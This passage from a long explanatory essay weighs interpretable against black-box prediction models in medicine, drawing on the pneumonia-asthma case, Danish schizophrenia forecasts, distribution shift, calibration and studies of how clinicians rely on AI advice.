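One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score used by courts in the United States that draws on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offenses had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that extra inputs can be useless, but it doesn't compare a readable model with a neural network. Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid is better evidence. The methods her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance.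 Being able to read the models helped the team correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching methods did.

Breiman's own results give Rudin some support, though not consistently. The forest was wrong most often on diabetes, where it beat the single tree by only about one case in a hundred. Its largest advantages were in reading digits and letters. But it was also often wrong about types of glass, where it beat the tree by about eight cases in a hundred.

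### If many models are good, is one of them simple?

Rudin also has a theoretical argument, based on Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about one crime. With 30 inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman used this to criticize statisticians who treated one such formula as the truth, while Rudin sees it as a reason to expect that one of the models that fit well is readable.

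Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in some class whose error L(f) on the training data is at most L(f̂) + θ. Here f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the user will accept. The argument then goes like this:

1. For many data sets, the Rashomon set is large.
2. A large set is likely to contain some complicated model together with all the models close to it, meaning those that give nearly the same predictions.
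3. Every complicated model has a simple model close to it.
4. So the set contains a simple model, which is nearly as accurate as the best one.

For example, suppose the best curve for age is wavy, and any curve that stays within 0.02 of it at every age is also good. Then a smooth curve that stays within that range is good too.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is not always true. Suppose the record in the drug and blood test example also has 20 irrelevant entries. For each one, a model could add 0.005 to the correct risk, subtract 0.005 or ignore the entry. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, models that are all nearly right. Yet no weighted sum of the entries comes close to any of them, because the best one gives everyone a risk of about 0.3 when the true values are 0.1 and 0.5. A tree with two levels of questions would get every case right. So a large number of good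 models doesn't guarantee a simple one unless the chosen kind of simple model suits the problem.

Rudin's 2018 paper says that a large set "probably" contains an interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a stronger claim, that a large set must contain a simpler model "under weak assumptions". How weak those assumptions are depends on the problem, as the examples of the drug and the test show.

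Some evidence suggests that these conditions often hold. Semenova and colleagues examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. In every case, the lowest training error fell at first and then stayed roughly level as the models became more complicated. But these experiments compared small trees with bigger trees and simple polynomials with more complicated ones, not with neural networks trained on whole hospital records.

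Noise may explain why the sets of about equally good models are often large. A problem is noisy in Rudin's sense if identical inputs can have different outcomes. Predicting illness is noisy because one of two patients with identical records may fall ill while the other stays well, but recognizing a chair in a photograph is not. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so analysts switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

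Rudin's conclusion that complex networks can't do much better than simple models on noisy problems seems too strong. Predicting the next word of a text is noisy by her definition, because the same opening can continue in many ways, yet enormous networks do it far better than any readable model. She classes language as a problem without noise, but the networks more likely succeed because language has a great deal of structure and they train on enough text to learn it despite the noise. Breiman's diabetes data covered 768 people and eight inputs, while Deep Patient learned from about 700,000 patients and 41,072 input descriptors, so a complicated model had more to learn and more data to learn it from.

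Even if a simple model exists, finding it can be a hard computing problem. Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick test to run first. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a data set, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

### The pneumonia model that favored asthma

The asthma rule that Lipton used as a warning came from a real project. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. They planned a clinical trial. On one of their data sets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. This means that, out of every hundred pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the network correctly ranked about nine more.

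The team had also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population.

The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use the network. They had found the asthma problem only because another model was readable, and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. It might, for instance, have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead, which had also learned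 that asthma was protective, but anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on another of the project's data sets. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The earlier rules hadn't mentioned chest pain or heart disease. In a 2017 AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the 1990s network had probably also learned that these lowered the risk, without anyone noticing. Fixing only the asthma problem would have left patients with those conditions in danger.

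Caruana and colleagues compared the models' AUCs on both of their tasks:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive, single inputs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models gave up almost no accuracy. The pneumonia test set probably had only about 470 deaths, so differences of 0.01 between models may be partly due to chance. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data. That would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the best additive model.

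AUC is also a flawed measure of how much a readable model gives up, because the test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients. Asthmatics among them therefore also died less often, and a model that used the dangerous rule would score higher than one without it. Some of the network's 0.09 lead on the first data set may have come from patterns that would have harmed patients if anyone had acted on them.

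Reading a model also helps only if the reader knows enough to spot its errors. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients, but nobody knows whether the jump at age 67 is real. Deleting the asthma term still leaves the team without an estimate of the risk for an asthmatic patient who stayed at home. The data include few such patients, so an expert has to supply that value.

### What the comparisons found

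In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods for clinical predictions. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning looked better by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. This fits Rudin's complaint that researchers often tune a new method carefully but not the methods they compare it with. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs, so the review is good evidence about small tables but weak evidence about networks that take in whole patient records.

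*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* tested such networks in 2018 at two hospital systems. It compared them with logistic regressions based on scores that hospitals already used:

| Prediction | Deep models, hospitals A and B | Clinical scores, hospitals A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.68 |
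| Stay of a week or more | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.74 |

These gaps are large enough to matter on a ward. If the alarm were set to predict 80% of deaths at hospital A, staff would have to check 7.4 patients for each death the deep model correctly predicted, compared with 14.3 for the clinical score.

However, the clinical score for death used 28 factors, while the deep models had access to tens of thousands of items per patient. In a fairer comparison in the study's supplement, a logistic regression that received the full record came within about 0.02 of the deep models on all three predictions. Most of the deep models' advantage therefore came from using more of the record. This gives Rudin's case only limited support, because a regression with thousands of inputs isn't readable either.

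The 2026 study of FlatASCEND gives a more recent comparison, though its purpose was different. Predictions of death from plain code counts had an AUC about 0.05 lower than predictions from the network's internal numbers in both sets of intensive-care records, and the gap was smaller among outpatients. A difference of 0.05 is too large to ignore, though a readable model with better-chosen inputs might close some of it, because code counts discard the order and timing of events.

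### Tables, pictures and notes

Rudin's claim is mainly about tables, in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. A pixel means almost nothing alone, and a rule about five pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Networks have a clear lead on images. On Breiman's digits, a single decision tree had an error rate of 17.1%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network built for the task.

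For images, Rudin proposes networks that are partly readable. One identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities to choose the species. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. A person can follow the final sum, which is the calculation that actually produces the prediction. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, and nobody can read how it computed that two throats were alike.

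Doctors' notes fall somewhere in between. Software can turn them into columns, as Miotto and colleagues did with their 300 topics, and a readable model can use those columns if the topics have sensible names. Any information lost in the conversion could reduce accuracy, but the 2018 hospital study can't show by how much. Only hospital B's records included notes, and the researchers warned against attributing differences between the hospitals to the notes, because the patients differed too.

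### The comparison missing from Deep Patient

Deep Patient's records were mostly tables of counts, so Rudin's claim should apply to it if it applies to hospital records at all. But we can't test the claim with the published results, because every version that Miotto and colleagues compared, including the one with raw counts, made its predictions with random forests, which Breiman graded F for interpretability. The rise in average AUC from 0.659 to 0.773 measures how much the network's representation helped the forests. A readable model could give up more or less accuracy than that.

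The loss in accuracy could well be smaller. The additive models beat the random forest in both of Caruana and colleagues' tasks, so the 0.791 that a random forest scored for schizophrenia on raw counts in the Deep Patient study is not an upper limit for readable models. On the other hand, Deep Patient fails the simple test for a large Rashomon set, because its results were well ahead of the others. But that test is meant for different learning methods, and here the method was always a random forest.

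For a proper comparison, someone with access to the Mount Sinai records could train a short risk score and an additive model of perhaps 50 terms for schizophrenia, run them on the same 76,214 test patients, and compare the results with Deep Patient's 0.853. If the additive model reached 0.84, it would order about one more pair in every hundred wrongly than Deep Patient does. Rudin has proposed requiring organizations that introduce black-box models to report figures of this kind.

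The additive model would also have a curve for the number of psychiatric visits and another for the number of times doctors ordered each blood test. If the risk rose steeply with orders for a test unrelated to psychosis, a psychiatrist could see that on the graph and ask why.

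## Trusting a prediction on its track record

A psychiatrist without a graph to read might still trust a risk score because the model's earlier scores have mostly turned out right. People trust weather forecasts for the same reason. Few people know how a forecaster arrived at a 70% chance of rain, but most have a rough idea of how often such forecasts are wrong.

The philosopher Alex John London defended this kind of trust in "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), as did Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma in "Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?" (2021). They emphasize different things, but the core of the case is this:

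1. A doctor may trust a prediction if the process behind it is reliable for such patients in the place where the doctor works.
2. Testing can show that a process is reliable there, even if nobody knows how it works inside.
3. Some opaque models have passed such tests.
4. So doctors may trust those models' predictions without an explanation.

The argument gives no support to an untested model, and it counts equally against a readable model whose accuracy nobody has checked.

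### Reliable for whom?

The link between trust and reliability comes from reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight, whether or not the believer can describe the process. Durán and Jongsma apply a version called computational reliabilism to medical AI. They look for evidence of reliability in checks of the program against its design and against the world, tests of whether its results survive small changes, its history of success and failure, and expert judgment.

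Laurence BonJour raised an objection to reliabilism in 1980. He imagined a man, Norman, with perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, yet most people feel that he isn't justified in believing it. A hospital that used an accurate but untested model would be in Norman's position. Durán and Jongsma can answer the objection because their list describes the evidence that Norman lacks, but their answer depends on how good that evidence is.

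A track record can be poor evidence of accuracy when it shows only that people were willing to use a tool. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis alarm from the records company Epic when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021. Its AUC was 0.63, and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed a harder objection in 1998, known as the generality problem. When a model gives a high score to a 19-year-old woman at a rural clinic, its reliability could be measured over everyone, over women, or over teenagers at rural clinics. It could be right about 90% of people overall and 60% of rural teenagers. Nobody can measure its reliability for her alone, since a group that narrow has one member. Hospitals can test a model on every group large enough to give a clear answer, but someone has to choose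 the groups, and reliabilism doesn't settle which ones matter.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

London, like Joel Dudley of the Deep Patient team, points out that doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. A closer example for psychiatry is lithium, which the Australian psychiatrist John Cade gave to ten patients with mania in 1949, and they improved. He had been looking for a poison in the urine of manic patients, and had used a lithium salt in his animal experiments mainly because it dissolved well. The poison theory led nowhere, but later trials confirmed that lithium helps, though researchers still disagree about why.

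A convincing mechanism, however, can lead doctors to prescribe a harmful drug. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs instead increased deaths. Of the 755 patients who took one of them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

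These cases show that a good trial can justify trust when no explanation is available. They give less reason to trust a typical prediction model, which, like Deep Patient, has passed tests only on old records.

A lithium tablet also contains the same salt in Denmark as in New York, whereas a model's inputs change whenever a hospital adopts new codes or orders different tests, even if its weights stay fixed. Drugs do affect people differently, as London could reply, but doctors manage this for lithium by measuring its level in the blood, because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one. They also know that the kidneys remove lithium, so they can predict that dehydration is dangerous. The lithium precedent therefore includes trials, lifelong monitoring and some knowledge of how the body handles the drug, even though its effect on mood remains unexplained.

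### Doctors are opaque too

The alternative to an opaque model is often a person whose reasoning is also opaque, as John Zerilli and colleagues argued in "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" (2019). No one can trace the activity in a psychiatrist's brain that led to a hunch, and the reasons the psychiatrist gives may not be the real ones. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none gave its position as a reason.

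Still, there are good reasons to test a model harder than one would test a new colleague. A colleague can question a psychiatrist about a case and learn something new, such as a symptom missing from the file. People also know from experience how other people go wrong, whereas a network may fail on a record that looks ordinary. And hospitals that use the same model share its mistakes, while psychiatrists' mistakes vary somewhat from one to another. But these differences don't show that a well-tested model deserves less trust than a doctor whose record nobody has examined.

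Clinicians' predictions aren't especially accurate here either. *Multimodal Machine Learning Workflows for Prediction of Psychosis* covers 334 patients who had either early warning signs of psychosis or recent depression. Clinicians missed 38.5% of the patients who later developed psychosis. Combining their estimates with models that used clinical and biological data reduced that to 15.4%. These percentages are consistent with 10 and then 4 missed cases out of 26, so the improvement may amount to six patients. Fewer missed cases can also mean more false alarms, although the combination was right in 85.9% of cases overall. If the result is confirmed, it supports using models alongside clinicians' judgment, even when both are opaque.

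### A test at two Danish hospitals

*Predicting diagnostic progression to schizophrenia or bipolar disorder via machine learning* (Hansen, Bernstorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly careful test. It used the records of 24,449 patients aged 15 to 59 who were being treated for other conditions by the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. On the day before each of 398,922 outpatient appointments, a model estimated whether the patient would receive a first diagnosis of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. The model made no predictions during a patient's first three months, since doctors might already be assessing the patient for one of these disorders.

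The team trained the models on 20,224 patients from the eastern and western parts of the region. It then tested them on 4,225 patients from two hospital sites in the middle, Silkeborg and Viborg. If a patient moved between the two areas, the team dropped the appointments after the move, so that nobody appeared in both groups. In the table, the model flags the 4% of appointments with the highest scores:

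| Diagnosis to predict | AUC at the two test sites | Share of flags that were right | Share of true cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either disorder | 0.64 | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.80 | 10.8% | 19.4% |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.62 | 8.4% | 9.9% |

The model for either disorder had an AUC of 0.70 on the training hospitals' data, so its AUC fell by 0.06 when it was tested a short distance away in the same health system. Hansen and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the patients or in how doctors diagnose them. Part of the drop may have occurred because the team chose the inputs and settings that scored highest on the training data, and the best of many attempts usually looks a little better than it is. Testing the model on other patients from the training hospitals, set aside until the end, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

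The study also compared readable and unreadable inputs by turning doctors' notes into numbers in three ways. The first method counted 365 words that psychiatrists use for symptoms. The second, TF-IDF, gives a word a high value if it is common in one note but rare in others. The third used transformers, which turn the text into a list of numbers with no individual meaning. TF-IDF with 1,000 words slightly outperformed the transformers, including one given extra training on the hospitals' own notes. This suggests that most of the useful information in the notes was in particular words or short phrases.

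XGBoost, the less readable of the two model types, outperformed logistic regression in every comparison. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs, while XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. The best system therefore used readable inputs, but nobody could follow its computation as a whole. The team didn't try a neural network for this final step because neural networks tend to do worse than trees on tabular data.

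The ten most important words for the joint model include "discharge", "the voices" and "female friends". "The voices" usually referred to hallucinations, and "female friends" often came up when a patient was seeing friends or had stopped seeing them. "The game" came from notes about patients playing board games on the ward, so it was partly a sign that the patient had been in the hospital. The top ten importance values add up to only 0.026, which is less than 3% of the total if the values for all 1,000 words add up to 1, as they normally do in XGBoost.

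### What forty flags are worth

An AUC of 0.80 sounds good, but a clinic also needs to know how many flags will be right. That share, which was called precision in Deep Patient's test, is known in medicine as the positive predictive value, or PPV. At the two test sites, a schizophrenia diagnosis followed 1,478 of 66,104 appointments, or 2.2%. For every 1,000 appointments, the numbers come out roughly like this:

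| | Diagnosis within five years | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 942 | 960 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

These figures count appointments, not patients. Only 134 patients at the test sites developed schizophrenia, and they account for all 1,478 appointments, about 11 each. The four correct flags could therefore all be for the same patient.

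Forty appointments picked at random would include about one true case, so the model does nearly five times better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. Hansen and colleagues suggest a focused diagnostic interview at the next appointment, and switching the model off for a long period if the patient has no symptoms. A clinic might well consider roughly nine interviews per correct flag worthwhile. Starting antipsychotic drugs because of a flag would be much harder to justify. Durán and Jongsma similarly hold that a reliable output can justify a belief without settling what a doctor should do about it.

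PPV depends on how common the disease is among the patients, as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 19.4%. Specificity is the share of other cases that the model leaves unflagged, here about 96.4%. Prevalence is the proportion of true cases among all cases, here 2.2%. In a general practice where two patients in 1,000 will develop schizophrenia, PPV would fall from 10.8% to about 1% even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, and there would be more than 90 false alarms for each correct flag.

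*Are We There Yet?*, a 2023 letter to the American Journal of Psychiatry, proposed that models of psychosis should have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 80% and a high PPV. In the Danish clinics, a model that just met the two 80% minimums would produce 18 correct flags and 196 false alarms per 1,000 appointments. Its PPV would be about 8%, lower than the actual model's, although it would catch four times as many cases. Among people who meet the strictest criteria for being at risk, about 22% develop psychosis within three years, and a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 53%. How trustworthy a flag is therefore depends on whom the clinic runs the model on, as well as on the model's accuracy.

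### Predicting an illness or predicting the clinic

Steven Kushner and Shalmali Joshi of Columbia University lead a project that uses claims from Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes, to try to predict which people with early psychosis will develop schizophrenia. *Faculty Leverage Machine Learning for Early Detection of Mental Illness* (Cantor, 2025) reports that about 8% of the people with psychosis in the data eventually do. The model relied mostly on which health services people used and how often, even when the care was unrelated to mental health. Kushner told NewYork-Presbyterian that his team had not expected this.

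It may be less surprising given the data. Insurance claims list services and diagnosis codes but say little about a patient's symptoms, so the model presumably had little else to use. Even so, there are several possible reasons why service use predicts schizophrenia:

- The illness may cause sleeplessness, injuries and crises that bring people to the hospital long before anyone recognizes it.
- People who see doctors often have more chances to receive any diagnosis.
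- A doctor who already suspects schizophrenia may book more appointments.

A model could have the same AUC in all three cases. The difference hardly matters if a health system only wants to estimate how many beds it will need, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to find patients earlier. The model mostly flags people whose doctors are already worried if frequent appointments reflect a doctor's suspicion, and it misses people who avoid doctors or can't get to one if they reflect opportunity. Joshi has warned about this second group, since a pattern that holds for most patients may not hold for those who use little care. A clinic could also change everyone's scores by scheduling more follow-up visits, even if nobody's health changed.

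The outcome also depends on the care system. Psychiatry has no blood test or scan that confirms schizophrenia, so a prediction counts as correct when a doctor later enters the diagnosis. In the United States, Black youths are more likely than white youths to be diagnosed with schizophrenia rather than a mood disorder with psychosis. If some of that difference reflects bias, copying the bias would improve a model's score. Columbia's team plans to have three clinicians review each patient's chart, which could reveal doubtful diagnoses unless the reviewers share the bias.

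The team's results also illustrate the generality problem. The model was more accurate overall for women than for men, but it missed a larger share of the women who developed schizophrenia than of the men who did. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would have concluded that the model worked well for women.

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the Danish models trained on notes may also be picking up suspicions that doctors have already written down. These models had higher AUCs than the model that used only structured data such as diagnoses and drugs, but the structured model raised its first correct flag earlier. The effect of raising the threshold also fits this explanation, since the joint model's flags were then more often right but came later, when they were less useful. When it flagged the top 4% of appointments, 13.0% of its flags were right, and the first correct one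 typically came about a year before the diagnosis. When it flagged only the top 1%, 20.4% were right, but the typical warning shrank to about four months.

### Models that failed in new places

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it meets in use. It was mild in Denmark, at least for schizophrenia, but it can make a model useless. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, Science, 2024) used data from several independent trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia to test models that predicted how patients would respond to treatment. The models were highly accurate within the trial they were developed on but no better than chance in the other trials. Combining data from several trials to predict outcomes in another didn't help.

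Opacity can't be the whole explanation. 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning-based models found to have predictive abilities no better than chance* lists the two methods as random forests and elastic net regression. An elastic net is a weighted sum trained to avoid large or unnecessary weights, so a person can often read it, yet it also failed to transfer. In *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Adam Chekroud told PsychiatryOnline that models built on small samples had generated more enthusiasm than they deserved.

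The trial models had a good track record until someone tested them on patients from other sources, so an excellent score from one source may be weak evidence of how well a model will predict other patients' outcomes. The Danish model would not necessarily fall to chance elsewhere, because predicting who will receive a diagnosis is a different task from predicting who will respond to a drug, and the Danish team had many more patients.

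One common reason for such failures is a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the test data but has no dependable connection with what the model is supposed to detect. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

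A person could have reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images without looking for pneumonia, just by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other source. To see whether a network could also tell the sources apart, the team trained one to identify the hospital. It was right more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. The team then built training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both sources, and the network performed as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two training sources. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network did better on images from those sources than with balanced training sets, but it did not improve on images from Indiana.

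The study supports London's second premise more than it may seem to. Zech's team exposed the shortcut largely by experiment, changing the training data and testing at a third hospital, without working out what any hidden unit did. But the team first had to suspect that the network was using the hospital as a cue. An ordinary test on images from the same two sources would have produced a score of 0.931 and shown no sign of a problem.

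### What each kind of test can miss

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the same source | Whether the model merely memorized its training cases | Shortcuts and local habits |
| External validation | Whether accuracy survives in another place or period | Shortcuts that work there too |
| Calibration check | Whether a stated risk of 10% means 10 in 100 | A model that cannot tell patients apart |
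| Monitoring | Whether performance changes during use | Damage done before outcomes are known |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better when doctors have the model | Rare harms and later changes |

A test on held-out patients is the easiest to run and is still common. *Development and validation of a machine learning model to identify individuals*, a study of psychosis risk, used the records of 406,268 young people from one Californian health system and validated its models on a random test set. Even with this many records, a habit shared by that system's doctors would appear in both the training and test sets.

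Even this basic test can go wrong if information leaks from one set to the other. Srivastava and Srivastava discuss a network that detected schizophrenia from EEG recordings with almost 100% accuracy, and warn that leakage between segments or subjects can inflate such results. Researchers often cut each person's recording into many short segments. If segments from the same person are in both the training and test sets, a network can classify the test segments correctly by recognizing the person.

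External validation means testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, reports that it is rare in psychiatry and that only 2% of smartphone-monitoring studies included it. It can also miss errors. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective might have passed at any hospital that also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Hansen and colleagues argue against making external validation a strict condition of publication, because success at one new hospital doesn't guarantee success at the next. They would rather test a model where doctors will use it. That is close to what reliabilism requires, though a hospital with few cases may be unable to test it precisely.

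AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUC even if its stated risks are wrong. If a model's risks were correct and a programmer halved them all, its AUC would stay the same, but patients with a 20% risk would be told it was 10%. A model is well calibrated if about 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% get the disease. Calibration isn't enough either, since a model that gave every Danish appointment a 2.2% risk of schizophrenia would be calibrated on average but useless. Morgado cites a review of psychiatric models based on brain scans in which none of the studies had assessed calibration.

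Ordinary training choices can make a model's stated risks inaccurate. In some versions of their models, the Danish team added artificial positive cases to the training data, twice as many as the real ones. For the joint model, that raises the share of positive cases from 4.8% to about 13%. Without a correction, its stated risks would probably be far too high. The flags wouldn't be affected, because the team chose them by rank, but a psychiatrist who read "13%" on the screen as a probability would be misled.

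Monitoring checks a model while people are using it, but it is slow for a five-year forecast. If the Danish model stopped working this year, the clinics could not measure its full five-year accuracy on this year's patients until 2031. In the meantime, they could watch its inputs and flags. A jump from 40 flags per 1,000 appointments to 80 would suggest that something had changed, perhaps the template for writing notes. But a model can also get worse while the number of flags stays the same.

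Using a model can also distort its track record. A flag may lead to an interview and then to a diagnosis that the patient would otherwise have received years later or not at all, in which case the flag counts as correct. Or early treatment may prevent the illness, and the flag counts as a false alarm. After a few years of use, the records reflect the model's effect on diagnosis and treatment as well as its accuracy, and better monitoring of the same figures would not separate the two.

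A randomized trial can test whether the flags help patients. Researchers would show the flags to some clinics, chosen at random, and compare how patients fared there and at the other clinics. This comes closest to the tests that justified lithium, and it could expose a danger that old records hide, like the asthma rule. But exposing the danger this way could put patients at risk, which is one practical reason to look inside the model first. Looking inside can't replace the trial, but researchers can use what they find to decide which patients to watch, or whether to start the trial at all. The trial's result applies to the version of the model tested, in the clinics that took part, and may no longer hold after an update.

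London's argument depends on opaque models having passed the right tests, which has not been shown for schizophrenia. Morgado finds that researchers have almost never assessed psychiatric models prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive. A trial of the Danish model would be difficult. If its flags reached about a fifth of future schizophrenia patients and brought each of their diagnoses forward by a full year, the average diagnosis across all such patients would come about ten weeks earlier. The two test sites had only 134 of these patients, so researchers would need many more hospitals to detect a difference of that size. They would also have to find out whether the earlier diagnoses improved patients' health.

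## What clinicians do when they are shown an explanation

Even an accurate model will do patients little good if doctors ignore its correct flags and act on its false ones. No model is always right, so doctors need to be able to tell when it is wrong, and many people expect explanations to help. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make medical AI's logic clear enough for clinicians to review.

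### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how confident they are in a system. Reliance is what a person does with a prediction. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends largely on its accuracy for the patients in question. A doctor can trust a bad model or distrust a good one, and what doctors say about a model may not reliably predict how they use it.

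In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to rate its advice as more useful but followed it less. Those "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those "not at all familiar".

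*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, while 11 reported a change in what clinicians did. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* describes doctors who felt comfortable with a psychiatric system because it explained its choices and because, as one said, they were "never surprised" by its advice. However, advice that doctors already expect may rarely change their decisions.

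*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Some experiments report only the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to match the advice. That figure doesn't show whether the changes were right, so other researchers count good and bad switches separately.

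In 2025, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* examined how dermatologists responded to right and wrong AI advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Because they rarely changed their answers even when they should have, the 86% is weak evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

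The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

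### More explanation, more agreement

The usual argument for explanations is that they show when a model has relied on something irrelevant, and that doctors will notice this and give the prediction less weight. If so, doctors who see explanations should reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the correct ones. As we have seen, an explanation may not match what the model computed, and then it may reveal nothing. Experiments with people test the rest of the argument.

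In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of cases. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed it 67.8% of the time when it was correct and 56.2% of the time when it was wrong. Those figures rose to 77.4% and 64.6% when participants also saw an explanation and separate advice from each type of data. The added information made people follow the AI more often but hardly improved their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

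The study's score for appropriate reliance still improved, from 61.8% to 66.9%. This score is the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Someone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%.

The improvement depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of advice that is correct, the fuller display changes the score by

9.6p − 8.4(1 − p) percentage points.

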